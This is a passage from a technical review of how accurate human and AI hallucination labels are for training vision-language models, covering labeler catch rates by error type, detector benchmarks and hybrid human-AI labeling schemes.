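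In *PVFH-Bench*, 95.3% of the labels for present objects and 99.1% of those for absent objects were valid, the same imbalance as in POPE. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examined Pascal VOC, an older image dataset in which people drew boxes around objects. Most of its label errors were missing boxes, especially for small objects, and wrong names were rare. The Pascal VOC and POPE audits count different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. If an annotator boxes two of three people in a photograph, Pascal VOC has a missing label, but POPE's answer to "Is there a person?" is still right.

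Error rates can also rise when researchers build new tests from old data. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a widely used set of labeled photographs, had error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's own. It also warns against tests labeled by the same models they are meant to evaluate, since a high score may only show that a model agrees with the labeler. Replacing human labels with AI labels therefore doesn't solve the problem of label errors by itself.

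### Human rankings as an answer key

These findings affect how to interpret a result in MM-RLHF, where GPT-4o chose the same answer as the human annotators on 74% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace human annotators. Their best evidence is that some questions were flawed and only the human annotators noticed.

GPT-4o's 74% is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on how the test treats ties. An untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 24%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the test presumably counted ties or unusable outputs as errors. The RLAIF-V audit counted ties in the labeler's favor, so GPT-4o's 74% can't be compared directly with LLaVA-NeXT's 96.7%. The two figures also differ because MM-RLHF's annotators ranked answers on helpfulness and ethics as well.

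Human annotators also disagree with each other about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two text-only datasets in which several annotators had compared the same answers. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. More than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as style, length or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

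SHEEP's annotators often disagreed, even though they were asked only about accuracy. Judging hallucination should depend less on taste than judging which answer is better overall, which is a reason to ask about accuracy separately.

### Which measure to use

The most relevant measure for training on preference pairs is how often the preferred answer is more accurate, with ties counted separately. Errors that a labeler misses at random do limited harm, but if the labeler always misses the same kind of error, the student may never learn to avoid it even though pair agreement stays high. The audited pairs should also consist of answers from the student being trained, since VLFeedback's accurate labels on other models' answers helped the student less.

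Corrections need a stricter check because training raises the probability of the corrected text itself. An auditor should look for errors that remain in that text and for edits that made a correct statement wrong. Exact agreement between annotators on which characters to mark matters much less.

Someone who wants to know how much a model hallucinates needs two other numbers: the share of false claims that the labeler catches, $s$, and the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects, $f$. If a share $\pi$ of all claims is false, the labeler will reject

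$$q=\pi s+(1-\pi)f$$

of them. Suppose that $s$ is 70% and $f$ is 5%. When 10% of a model's claims are false, the labeler rejects 11.5%, which looks like a good estimate. If training then reduces the true rate to 2%, the labeler still rejects 6.3%. The real improvement is 80%, but the labels show only 45%, and more than three quarters of the remaining rejections are mistakes.

Estimating $s$ and $f$ requires several people to check individual claims in randomly chosen answers, including claims that the labeler accepted, because pair agreement doesn't measure either one. The checkers also need to be able to mark cases as unclear, as Neuhaus and Hein's annotators could. Otherwise, when people disagree about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, one of them will be recorded as wrong.

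## Tests of which errors automatic labelers miss

A labeler's catch rate is an average over many kinds of error, so a labeler that catches 70% of all false claims might catch nearly every invented object but hardly any wrong positions.

The corrections in the RLHF-V study give some idea of how common each kind of error is. Yu and colleagues report that 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other things. These are the mistakes people noticed in one 2023 model's answers, so the mix may be different for a current model.

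### Errors that the labeler never asks about

For FGAIF, Jing and Du had the labeler check only objects, attributes and relations. They count positions, interactions and actions that involve two or more objects as relations. The detector in HSA-DPO covers the same three types. Neither project has a type for counts or text in the image. In RLHF-V's data, numbers and "other" errors together make up 23.3% of the corrections.

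A wrong count can be caught only if ChatGPT keeps the number when it turns the sentence into a claim. LLaVA 1.5 can reject "there are three bicycles", but if ChatGPT reduces "three bicycles lean against the wall" to "there are bicycles", LLaVA 1.5 will correctly confirm the claim and the wrong number will go unnoticed. Of the six errors in the café description, only the cat, the red coat and the position of the bicycles clearly fit the three types.

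Adding a question can fix a labeler's failure to check for a type of error, but errors it checks for and still can't detect require a better model or a sharper image. Suppose a labeler's questions cover every error type in RLHF-V's mix except numbers and "other", and it catches 80% of the errors they cover. It would then catch 61% of all errors, and perfect detection on the same questions would raise that only to 77%.

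### Planted errors in captions

Jin and colleagues measured how many errors of each type current models find. They used 3,079 captions from *HalLoc*, into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. They also tested HalluScope-8B, a detector they trained from Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows the share of inserted errors each model found.

| Model | Objects (%) | Attributes (%) | Relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
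| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| HalluScope-8B | 92.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |

All three general-purpose models missed relation errors most often. GPT-5.5 missed 36% of them, compared with 15% of invented objects. Position errors make up 28% of RLHF-V's object, attribute and position errors. If GPT-5.5 missed RLHF-V's errors at the same rates, with position errors counted as relation errors, position errors would make up 46% of the ones it missed.

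Training almost closed the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B found 15% of the relation errors, and HalluScope-8B, which was trained from it, found 88%, so poor image perception was probably not the main obstacle for Qwen3-VL-8B. But the training also updated the part of the model that processes images, so HalluScope-8B's perception may have improved. HalluScope-8B may also just mark more text, which would raise its score because these figures don't penalize false alarms.

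The small detectors that *HalLoc* trained on its own data were not especially weak on relations either. In captions, the best one found 70% of the wrong words for objects, 60% for attributes and 71% for relations, with similar precision.

Planted errors are useful because researchers know where they are. But they may be easier or harder to find than a model's own errors, and some aren't errors at all. In *HalLoc*, crowdworkers checked a sample and found that 91% of the planted errors were false statements about the image.

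### The SHROOM-Visions competition

In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report on a competition to find hallucinated spans. It used the SHEEP dataset, which contains models' answers and answers in which people planted errors. The 27 teams entered 623 sets of predictions in English, Chinese, French and Italian. They had about 15,200 labeled answers for training and were tested on about 4,900 others.

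The main measure of location is the overlap between a system's marks and the pooled marks of all annotators. The best systems averaged 0.51 across the four languages. That can't be compared directly with the overlap of 0.42 between individual annotators, because pooling makes the target larger. Systems also get full credit for leaving an answer unmarked if no annotator marked it, so a system that marks nothing averages 0.19.

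A team that prompted a model without training it, which is closer to how most AI feedback works, averaged 0.43. Another team's detector used only the text and still averaged 0.34, almost halfway between the score for marking nothing and the best systems' scores, so some wording is evidently suspicious whatever the image shows.

Vázquez and colleagues also scored each type of error. The F1 scores below are averages over the four languages. "Best" is the average of the highest score in each language.

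| Type of error | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Misreading of text | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Mischaracterization | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Invention | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Other | 0.03 | 0.18 |

One likely reason the systems did best on counts and text is that these errors are easy to locate. If an answer gets the number of bicycles wrong, the error must be in the number. An invention can run through a whole sentence, and annotators often disagree about how much of it to mark. The low score for inventions may therefore come more from mismatched boundaries than from missed errors. That would also explain why objects were the easiest type in the HalLoc captions.

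The systems usually did better on planted errors than on errors that models made themselves. The table shows the overlap for the best system in each language and for a baseline that marks nothing.

| Language | Best system, planted errors | Best system, random model answers | Marking nothing, planted errors | Marking nothing, random model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
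| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Italian | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The real gap is probably larger, because many of the random answers contain no errors, and a labeler gets full credit on those for marking nothing. If the best system in English correctly marked nothing in half of those answers, its overlap on the answers with errors would be 0.42, compared with about 0.55 for planted errors. Tests that rely on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a labeler would do on a student's answers.

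Systems also marked nothing in some answers that the annotators had marked. On average, they left 34.9% of the test answers unmarked, while the annotators left 18.5% unmarked. Part of the difference arises because an answer counts as marked by the annotators if even one of them objected to something.

### Current models on HalluWord

*HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) has the newest results. It collected 9,000 unaltered answers from six vision-language models and tested whether labelers could identify the individual wrong words. The table shows F1 scores (in percent) on answers from three of the six models, along with the share of words that were hallucinated.

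| Labeler | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.7 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.3 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| OmniDetect-27B | 78.9 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0 | 47.3 | 52.4 |
| HalluScope-8B | 53.5 | 31.0 | 35.4 |
| *Share of words hallucinated* | *15.6* | *6.4* | *7.1* |

GPT-6.1 Sol has an advantage because it helped create the labels. OmniDetect-27B is Shi and colleagues' own detector, which they trained from Qwen3.8-27B.

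All five labelers did worse on the two newer models. This may be because newer models make fewer errors, even if those errors are no harder to spot. A labeler that catches 70% of wrong words and wrongly marks 3% of correct ones would have an F1 of 75% on LLaVA's answers but 65% on GLM's, because GLM makes fewer errors and false alarms would be a larger share of the words marked.

HalluScope-8B did best on the HalLoc captions but worst on HalluWord. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since HalluWord requires marking the smallest wrong word and HalluScope-8B learned to mark longer spans. HalluScope-8B is also smaller than Qwen3.8-27B. Still, a high score on planted errors doesn't guarantee a high score on real ones.

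Jin and colleagues' feedback experiment supports the same conclusion. Over four rounds, they gave each model HalluScope-8B's diagnosis of its AMBER descriptions and had it try again. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 33.3% to 20.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 54.2% to 52.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Either the detector missed most of the newer model's errors, or the newer model didn't fix the ones the detector found.

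### Counting, text and spatial relations

Shi and colleagues divide their questions into ten categories. Every method they compared by category scored highest on questions about counts and text, as in SHROOM-Visions. OmniDetect-27B reached 80.7% on text and 80.3% on counting, but only 60.3% on shape and 59.0% on size. Its score on spatial questions was in between.

These categories describe the question rather than the error, so an answer to "How many cars are there?" can give the right number and the wrong color. More importantly, a labeler can do well on counting questions without being able to count. Across the benchmark, 57% of answers contain a hallucination. If the number were wrong in 57% of the counting answers and there were no other errors, a labeler that marked every number as a hallucination would have an F1 of 73%. It would be useless for choosing between the answers in a preference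 pair, because it would mark both the correct count and the wrong one.

MHALO, a 2025 benchmark, uses a more detailed list of 12 error types. It separates errors of perception, such as a wrong color or misread text, from errors of reasoning, such as a wrong comparison or calculation. Jin and colleagues tested newer models on it but broke down the results by data source instead of error type. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 75% on general mathematics problems and 64% on geometry. It scored lowest on the two sources closest to the training studies in this field, with 53% on answers from RLHF-V and 45% on descriptions from M-HalDetect.

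Jin and colleagues report F1 scores by error type on their own test set of 733 answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.6% on spatial relations and 38.0% on numerical relations, such as which of two groups is larger. HalluScope-8B scored 56.5% and 56.1%, respectively. But on calculation errors, HalluScope-8B scored only 15.8%, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.

Those results mostly measure agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which created the labels. Three people who each checked 100 answers judged the labels correct in 76% to 80% of cases. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which had inserted many of the errors, reached an overall F1 of only 53% in reproducing the labels when both the location and the type had to be right.

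### Why labelers might miss these errors

Low effective resolution is a plausible reason that automatic labelers miss some errors. A labeler can't check a sign or count distant bicycles if they cover only a few pixels in the version of the image it receives. However, none of these studies varied the labeler's image resolution and counted the missed errors by type.

Two experiments offer indirect evidence. *HalLoc* added noise to the parts of images that showed correctly described objects. Even with the strongest noise, its detector's average estimated probability of hallucination rose only from 19.7% to 20.8%. The detector may have relied more on the text than on the image, in which case a sharper image wouldn't help much.

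In the other experiment, Shi and colleagues gave OmniDetect-27B the correct answer to each question. Its average F1 rose from 70.1% to 74.2% on answers from the five models whose labels it had trained on, and from 64.5% to 70.2% on Qwen3.5-4B's. So lacking the correct answer explains some of the mistakes, but most of the gap to a perfect score remained. The correct answer doesn't cover every detail in a response, and some of the remaining gap may come from disagreements about which word to mark.

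**Plausible combinations and a tendency to agree.** A labeler may accept a false claim because it fits the scene, or because it tends to answer "yes". *HalLoc* tested this with yes/no questions about attributes, relations and scenes that often occur together. Half of the questions had "yes" as the true answer. The paper reports the overall share of "yes" answers and the share of true claims accepted, which together give the share of false claims accepted:

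$$\text{false claims accepted} = 2\times\text{share of "yes" answers}-\text{true claims accepted}$$

| Claim about | True claims accepted (%) | False claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 29–33 | 29–35 |
| Relations | 74–75 | 31–46 |
| Scenes | 63–66 | 96–97 |

The ranges cover two sets of questions, one with claims that the wording made plausible and one with claims that the image made plausible.

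The model accepted almost every false claim about the scene, such as the weather or the location. It rejected about two thirds of the claims about attributes, so it wasn't agreeing with everything. But it rejected true and false attribute claims equally often, which is no better than guessing. It did best on relations, the type that general models missed most often in the HalLoc captions.

This result weakens the argument that yes/no questions are a safe way to use an unreliable model. But the paper is from 2025, and current labelers may do much better. The test also had no questions about invented objects. The nearest evidence on those comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized only about two in five of the objects it had invented.

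**Claim splitting.** Splitting an answer into claims can lose information before the labeler checks the claims against the image. "Three bicycles lean against the wall to the right of the door" might become "there are bicycles" and "the bicycles lean against the wall". Both claims are true of the café photograph, but they leave out the original sentence's two errors, the number of bicycles and their position relative to the door. This could happen even in RLAIF-V, which doesn't limit its claims to a fixed list of types.

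None of these studies measured how often this happens. Researchers could easily do so by splitting answers that contain planted errors and counting how many of the errors still appear in the questions. That would separate the splitter's mistakes from the labeler's.

Splitting also can't reveal omissions, because every question comes from something the answer mentions. The labeler therefore can't distinguish a careful description from one that leaves out the difficult parts.

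### Errors that people overlook

People also miss errors, and the SHROOM-Visions results can be used to estimate how often. A system that marks nothing gets credit only for answers that no annotator marked. Its scores on the 1,600 answers with planted errors imply that there were about 46 such answers (2.9%). With only one annotator per answer, at least as many would have gone unmarked. Some of the unmarked answers may not be oversights.

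Vázquez and colleagues don't report whether any system found the errors in those 46 answers. If one did, the scoring would have counted its marks as false alarms, as it would for any other real error that the annotators missed. For inventions, the highest precision in each language was only 45% to 51%, but some of the marks that didn't match the annotators' may have been correct.

Researchers could check the marks that only the model made by showing them to people and asking those people to look at the image again. The corrected labels for POPE suggest that a second look would be worthwhile. But people may be too willing to accept a model's marks, so the sample should also include some random marks.

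### Evidence for each type of error

The table shows the main results, all from 2026. The figures for planted errors are for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the HalLoc captions. The F1 scores are the best from SHROOM-Visions, which used human marks as the answer key.

| Type of error | Share of RLHF-V's corrections | Planted errors found | Best F1 against human marks | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
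| Invented object | 41.2% | 85%, 82% | 0.32 | LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized two in five of its own (2026) |
| Wrong attribute | 10.0% | 73%, 68% | 0.34* | Lowest HalluWord scores were on size and shape questions (November 2026) |
| Wrong position or relation | 20.3% | 64%, 52% | 0.34* | F1 of 52–57% against Gemini 3 Pro's labels (2026) |
| Wrong number | 16.5% | – | 0.61 | Among the two highest HalluWord categories (November 2026) |
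| Wrong action | 5.3% | – | 0.34* | None |
| Misread text | Not listed separately | – | 0.52 | Among the two highest HalluWord categories (November 2026) |
| Wrong scene | Not listed separately | – | – | A model accepted 96–97% of plausible false claims (2025) |
| Omission | Not listed | – | – | None |

*One score for all visible content that an answer describes incorrectly, which includes attributes, positions and actions.

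The best-supported weakness is that general models missed errors about relations more often than errors about objects or attributes. But that evidence comes from planted errors, and SHROOM-Visions can't confirm it on real errors because it doesn't score relations separately. The high scores for counts and text show that labelers can often locate these errors, but not that they can reliably tell a right number or name from a wrong one.

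None of these studies directly compares people with AI labelers on any type of error. In a direct comparison, both would have to mark the same answers independently, and other people would have to check every mark they disagreed on. SHROOM-Visions comes closest, but it treats the human marks as correct, so it can't show an AI labeler doing better than the annotators.

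## Experiments that add a small human-labeled set to many AI labels

Human labels are expensive and AI labels are cheap, so researchers have combined many AI labels with a few human ones. How well this works depends on how the human labels are used. Researchers have used them to add training pairs, tune a detector, settle labels that two models disagree about, and fix errors that a model has already highlighted.

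### Extra training pairs

In the RLAIF-V study, Yu and colleagues simply added RLHF-V's human corrections to their own AI-labeled pairs. The model trained on both was more trustworthy than the one trained on the AI-labeled pairs alone. They show the gain in a chart but don't give a number for it in the text.

This does not contradict the poor results of their hybrid pairs, because the mixture keeps each correction paired with the answer it corrects, so the pairs remain local edits.

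It's less clear that the improvement came from human judgment. Yu and colleagues also added pairs from HA-DPO, which contain GPT-4's corrections, and those improved the model too. The benefit might come from corrections of any kind, or just from more varied data. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one training run with an equal number of extra AI-labeled pairs and another with AI corrections of the same answers.

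Another option is to train on automatic feedback first and collect human labels afterwards. *ViGoR* (2024) first trained a LLaVA model on automatically generated rewards. Then 15 professional annotators labeled 15,440 of that model's image descriptions, which were used to train a reward model. The annotators therefore spent their time on errors that remained after the automatic training.

That is a sensible order, but 15,440 descriptions is not a small set. Annotating them took about three weeks. If the annotators worked full time, they spent about 1,800 hours, or 7 minutes per description. The researchers had also planned to use more varied images from the ADE20K dataset, but switched to simpler COCO photographs because the ADE20K images were too tiring to annotate. The reward model may have learned less about cluttered scenes as a result.

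### Tuning data for a detector

Human labels can be used to train a detector, which can then label any number of answers. HSA-DPO trained its detector on a small set of labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V instead. *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx, 2024) tested how few human labels a detector needs if it is pre-trained on artificial errors.

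The method starts with 121,000 automatically generated conversations about images, in which phrases are linked to the parts of the image they describe. It blanks out some of the linked phrases and fills the gaps with T5, a text-only language model. In a correct caption of the café photograph, "a woman in a green coat" might become "a woman in a straw hat". T5 doesn't receive the image, so its phrase fits the sentence but is probably false. The detector learns to mark the new phrases as hallucinated and the original ones as accurate. Some of these labels are wrong, because T5 sometimes produces a vaguer phrase that is still true.

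After this pre-training, the detector learned from 500, 1,000 or 10,000 human-labeled examples from M-HalDetect. It had to find the spans itself, and a span counted as correct if it had the right label and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the annotators' span, using the same kind of overlap measure as for SHEEP.

A detector based on LLaVA-1.6 13B reached an F1 of 18.0% when trained on 500 human-labeled examples. Pre-training it on 121,000 artificial examples first raised the F1 to 25.3%. Without pre-training, 10,000 human-labeled examples gave 31.5%, so pre-training provided a little over half the gain that the additional 9,500 human-labeled examples did. If F1 rises by the same amount each time the number of human labels doubles, reaching 25.3% without pre-training would take about 2,500 human-labeled examples. On that estimate, the artificial examples replaced about 2,000 human-labeled ones.

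Pre-training helped most at 500 and 1,000 examples. Whitehead and colleagues report that it narrowed the gap between the scores at 500 and 10,000 examples from 13.5 points to 6.2, which implies that it did not improve this model's score at 10,000. Pre-training also helped the 7-billion-parameter detectors less than the 13-billion-parameter ones.

The detector's performance depended on how the artificial errors were made. When the method replaced random stretches of text instead of phrases linked to the image, the detector did worse at every size of the human-labeled set, and with 10,000 human labels it did worse than with no pre-training at all. Filling the gaps with random phrases also hurt performance when human labels were scarce, presumably because the detector could identify the out-of-place phrases from the text alone.

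Training on the artificial examples first and the human-labeled ones afterward worked better than mixing the two. Whitehead and colleagues suggest this is because the artificial data is noisier and has a different distribution. A few hundred human labels would also be a tiny share of a mixture, whereas fine-tuning on them last can correct tendencies the model learned from the artificial data.

An F1 of 31.5% is still low. Most of the difficulty seems to be in finding where an error begins and ends, since the detectors reached up to 81.6% when they were given the spans and only had to classify them. Whitehead and colleagues did not train a vision-language model with their detectors' labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much 500 human labels would reduce hallucination.

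Later results from Shi and colleagues suggest that a labeled set can also be useful for models it doesn't cover. Training their OmniDetect detector on labeled answers from five vision-language models raised its average F1 on those models' answers by 12.5 points. Its F1 rose by about 12 points on answers from Qwen3.5-4B, whose answers were not in the labeled set. But this took more than 66,000 labeled answers, most labeled entirely by AI.

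Shi and colleagues also tested probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal states to detect hallucinations. A probe normally needs labels for each model it monitors, but they trained one on labels for LLaVA-1.5-7B and adapted it to other models using only unlabeled answers. The table compares the adapted probe's F1 scores with those of a similar probe trained on each model's own labels.

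| Model monitored | Probe with the model's own labels (%) | Probe with LLaVA-1.5-7B's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| InternVL2-4B | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1 | 47.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1 | 42.1 |

New labels would have added only two or three points for two of the models, but twelve for GLM. A developer who wants to reuse old labels on a new student would therefore need at least a few new ones to find out how much new labels would help.

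### Rulings on disputed labels

For their HalluWord dataset, Shi and colleagues had two models label every answer and sent the disagreements to people. GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude 5.0 Opus each received the image, the question, the answer and a reference answer, and listed the hallucinated words. The outcome for the 92,046 answers was as follows:

| The two models' labels | Share of answers | Number of answers | Next step |
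|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 83.34% | 76,710 | Keep the labels |
| Partly the same | 8.23% | 7,580 | Keep the shared words; a person checks the others |
| Other disagreements | 8.43% | 7,760 | A person reviews the answer |

People looked at about 15,300 answers instead of 92,046, and for half of those they had to check only the disputed words. Some disputes were about whether a claim was false, and others were only about which word to mark.

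The saving depends on the answers being short. HalluWord's answers average nine words, so the two models have few words to disagree on. If the models disagreed at the same rate per word on longer answers, and the disagreements were independent, they would give identical labels to only about 27% of 64-word answers, the average length in RLHF-V's data. People would have to review the other 73%. For detailed descriptions, it would make more sense to compare the models' labels for each claim and send only the disputed claims to a person.

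The more serious weakness is that this procedure never sends a person an error that both models miss. Suppose 40,000 answers each contain one error, and each model misses 5% of these errors. If the models' misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 100 errors. If half of the errors one model misses are also missed by the other, that number rises to 1,000.

The two models may well have overlooked the same errors, because both followed instructions to treat the reference answer as correct. GPT-6.1 Sol had checked the reference answers for ambiguity beforehand, but any wrong answer that passed could mislead both models in the same way. The instructions also said not to mark a detail merely because it was hard to verify. SHEEP's human annotators had the opposite rule, so some details that both models left unmarked in HalluWord might have counted as hallucinations in SHEEP.

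The reference answers may also explain much of the agreement. When GPT-6.1 Sol later marked answers from the same five models without seeing the reference answers, its average F1 against the finished labels was only 70.5%. Its instructions also differed, so the missing reference answers may not be the sole cause of the low score. Agreement between two models provides less independent confirmation when it comes from sharing the same reference answers than when both reach the same conclusion from the image.

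Shi and colleagues had people audit 300 answers, but they drew these from answers in which both models had marked some of the same words, so the audit couldn't reveal errors that both had overlooked. They reported that five of the questions were unsuitable for this kind of labeling, but didn't report an error rate for the labels.

Many answers were in neither the review nor the audit. About 52,500 of the finished answers are labeled free of hallucination. Even if that group includes every answer in the table's last row, at least 44,000 answers, almost half of the dataset, are in it because neither model marked anything. Most of these labels may well be right, but a random check of a few hundred would have provided evidence.

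Cui and colleagues took the opposite approach to difficult cases for DreamRealm. Twelve annotators judged whether each edited image supported its proposed answer and discarded any sample they were unsure about. This helps explain how they could review 500 samples an hour for less than one US cent each. A person reviewed every sample in the finished dataset, but it probably contains few borderline cases, so a model trained on it gets little training on them.

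### Targeted labels for text-only models

*RLTHF* shows how much it can matter which examples people label, though its experiments involved no images. It used two large sets of human-labeled pairs, HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. The method starts with AI labels for all the pairs and then replaces a small share of them with human ones:

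1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices, then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculate how much higher it scores GPT-4o's preferred answer than the other one.
3. If the difference is large and positive, they keep the label. If it is strongly negative, they assume that GPT-4o was wrong and reverse the label without asking anyone.
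4. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between, starting near the strongly negative end.
5. A new reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and the human labels, and the process repeats.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own choices. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers concentrated these labels in a random quarter of each dataset, where people labeled about one pair in four. The reward model then labeled the rest.

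The researchers also used the resulting labels to train language models with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o and randomly placed human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
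| Human labels only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Targeting the human labels raised the win rate on HH-RLHF by 8.9 points, compared with 3.3 points for placing the same number at random. Random placement should help less, because if GPT-4o labels three in four pairs correctly, three quarters of the randomly placed human labels only duplicate GPT-4o's.

Targeting also did slightly better than using human labels for everything. The researchers attribute this to leaving out noisy pairs, since the full human datasets contain mistakes and biases too.

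Choosing the right pairs for humans to label improved accuracy only slightly by itself. In the standard version, the researchers also repeat each human label four times in the reward model's training data and leave out many of the doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labeling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with the 87.7% reached when both were used. A few hundred corrections mixed into a large AI-labeled set could have just as little effect if the set still contains thousands of labels with the mistakes the corrections were meant to fix.

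Like HalluWord's method, this one can miss consistent biases in the AI labels. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers for no good reason, the reward model can learn this preference and assign high confidence to the labels it affects. People check some of the high-confidence labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to notice that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task, but probably not to find a specific bias.

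Visual hallucinations might be harder to target this way. A reward model for text receives all the information that the annotators have. But if an AI labeler can't read the sign above a café door because its image is too blurry, a reward model with the same image encoder can't read it either, and may not detect any uncertainty.

### Human edits guided by a model

A detector can also save people time when they correct an answer. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that evaluates every token of a description and highlights those it classifies as wrong. Annotators see these highlights while they correct the description.

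The reward model needed no human labels of hallucinations. A text-only Llama model made small changes to accurate captions and answers, such as changing "left" to "right" or one duck to four, and the altered tokens served as examples of errors. The changes to captions covered eight categories, including counts, text, small objects and spatial relations. The reward model did worst on spatial relations.

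Three annotators timed themselves correcting model-written captions. They had token-level highlights for one set and only a verdict on each whole caption for another.

| Annotator | Verdict on the whole caption (s) | Highlighted tokens (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 101.7 | 31.2 |
| B | 109.1 | 32.9 |
| C | 121.3 | 34.4 |
| Average | 110.7 | 32.8 |

The highlights made the annotators 3.4 times as fast. At these speeds, 1,400 corrections, the number in RLHF-V, would take about 13 hours instead of 43.

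However, the experiment measured only speed, not the quality of the corrections. Annotators can work quickly by fixing the highlighted words and skimming the rest, which is likely to leave errors that weren't highlighted. Fu and colleagues had annotators cross-check the corrected captions afterwards, which may catch some of these errors but takes time that isn't included in the table. The two sets also contained different captions, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap because the results were consistent for all three annotators.

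The reward model would certainly fail to highlight some errors. In a human evaluation of 100 captions written by three other models, its false-negative rate for sentences was between 8.7% and 10.5%. On the usual definition, it missed about one in ten sentences that contained an error. If annotators fixed everything it highlighted and nothing else, the missed sentences would remain, and DPO would treat them as part of the better answer.

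An experiment could test this by giving annotators the same captions with and without highlights, in rotation, and having other people look for the errors that remain. It should include captions in which the reward model highlighted nothing.

Developers could also show people only the captions with highlights, but the rest would go unchecked. In a random sample of 3,000 captions from PixelProse, a large set of AI-written descriptions, the reward model flagged errors in 22.4%. If every caption took the average time, correcting only those would take about 6 hours, compared with 27 hours for all 3,000 with highlights and 92 hours without. Most of the saving relative to the 27 hours comes from skipping the captions without highlights.

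Highlights can also help a model correct itself, but less reliably. Of 800 captions by GPT-4V, the reward model flagged 25. When GPT-4V saw the highlights, it revised 21 of the 25, and human evaluators judged 12 better and 2 worse. Without the highlights, it revised 15, and evaluators judged only 2 better. GPT-4V improved fewer than half of the flagged captions even with the highlights, which leaves a role for human editors.

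### Which examples people should see

The studies above chose examples for human labeling mostly at random or by disagreement. A developer could also choose them by type of error, for instance by having people check only claims about the positions of objects, which AI labelers are known to judge poorly. The following example compares the three methods.

Suppose that an AI labeler has judged 10,000 claims and made 600 mistakes. Another labeler judges the same claims and disagrees with it on 1,000 of them, including 400 of the mistakes. Both labelers are wrong on the other 200 mistakes. Claims about positions make up 1,500 of the total and account for 240 of the mistakes, 90 of which both labelers made. The budget allows people to check 500 claims.

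| How the 500 claims are chosen | Mistakes found | Found mistakes that both labelers made |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all claims | 30 | 10 |
| At random from the disputed claims | 200 | 0 |
| At random from the claims about positions | 80 | 30 |

**Random selection** can find any kind of mistake, but it wastes most checks on labels that were already right and is poor at finding rare problems, such as any missed objects in Long and colleagues' labels. Its main advantage is that the results are representative, so researchers can also use them to estimate the labeler's error rate.

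**Selection by disagreement** finds by far the most mistakes per dollar, but it misses any mistake that both labelers make. It works best when the labelers have different weaknesses, so two models with different image encoders and training data would be better than two versions of the same model. Disputed cases may also be hard for people. SHEEP's annotators often disagreed, so one person's ruling on a disputed claim isn't always more reliable than the labels it replaces.

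**Selection by type of error** can find shared mistakes, but only of the chosen type. In the example, it misses all 360 mistakes about other things. It also requires knowing the type in advance, which is easy if the claim mentions a position but harder if someone has to predict what is wrong with an answer. Gemma3's labels for SHEEP, for example, matched an annotator's on only about half of the models' answers. This method also can't find errors that the labeler's questions leave out.

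A developer can combine these methods. If people checked 400 disputed claims and 100 claims on which the labelers agreed, they would find about 160 mistakes among the disputed claims and 2 among the others. Correcting 2 mistakes would not be enough to repair the training data, but those 2 mistakes would be the only evidence that the labelers share any. If both were about positions, the developer could focus the next round of checks on claims of that type, including those that neither labeler had questioned.

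## Statistical methods for using a small human sample

A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate the average error in 10,000 AI labels, though not to identify which ones are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. For an average, it gives the same formula as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians had used for decades.

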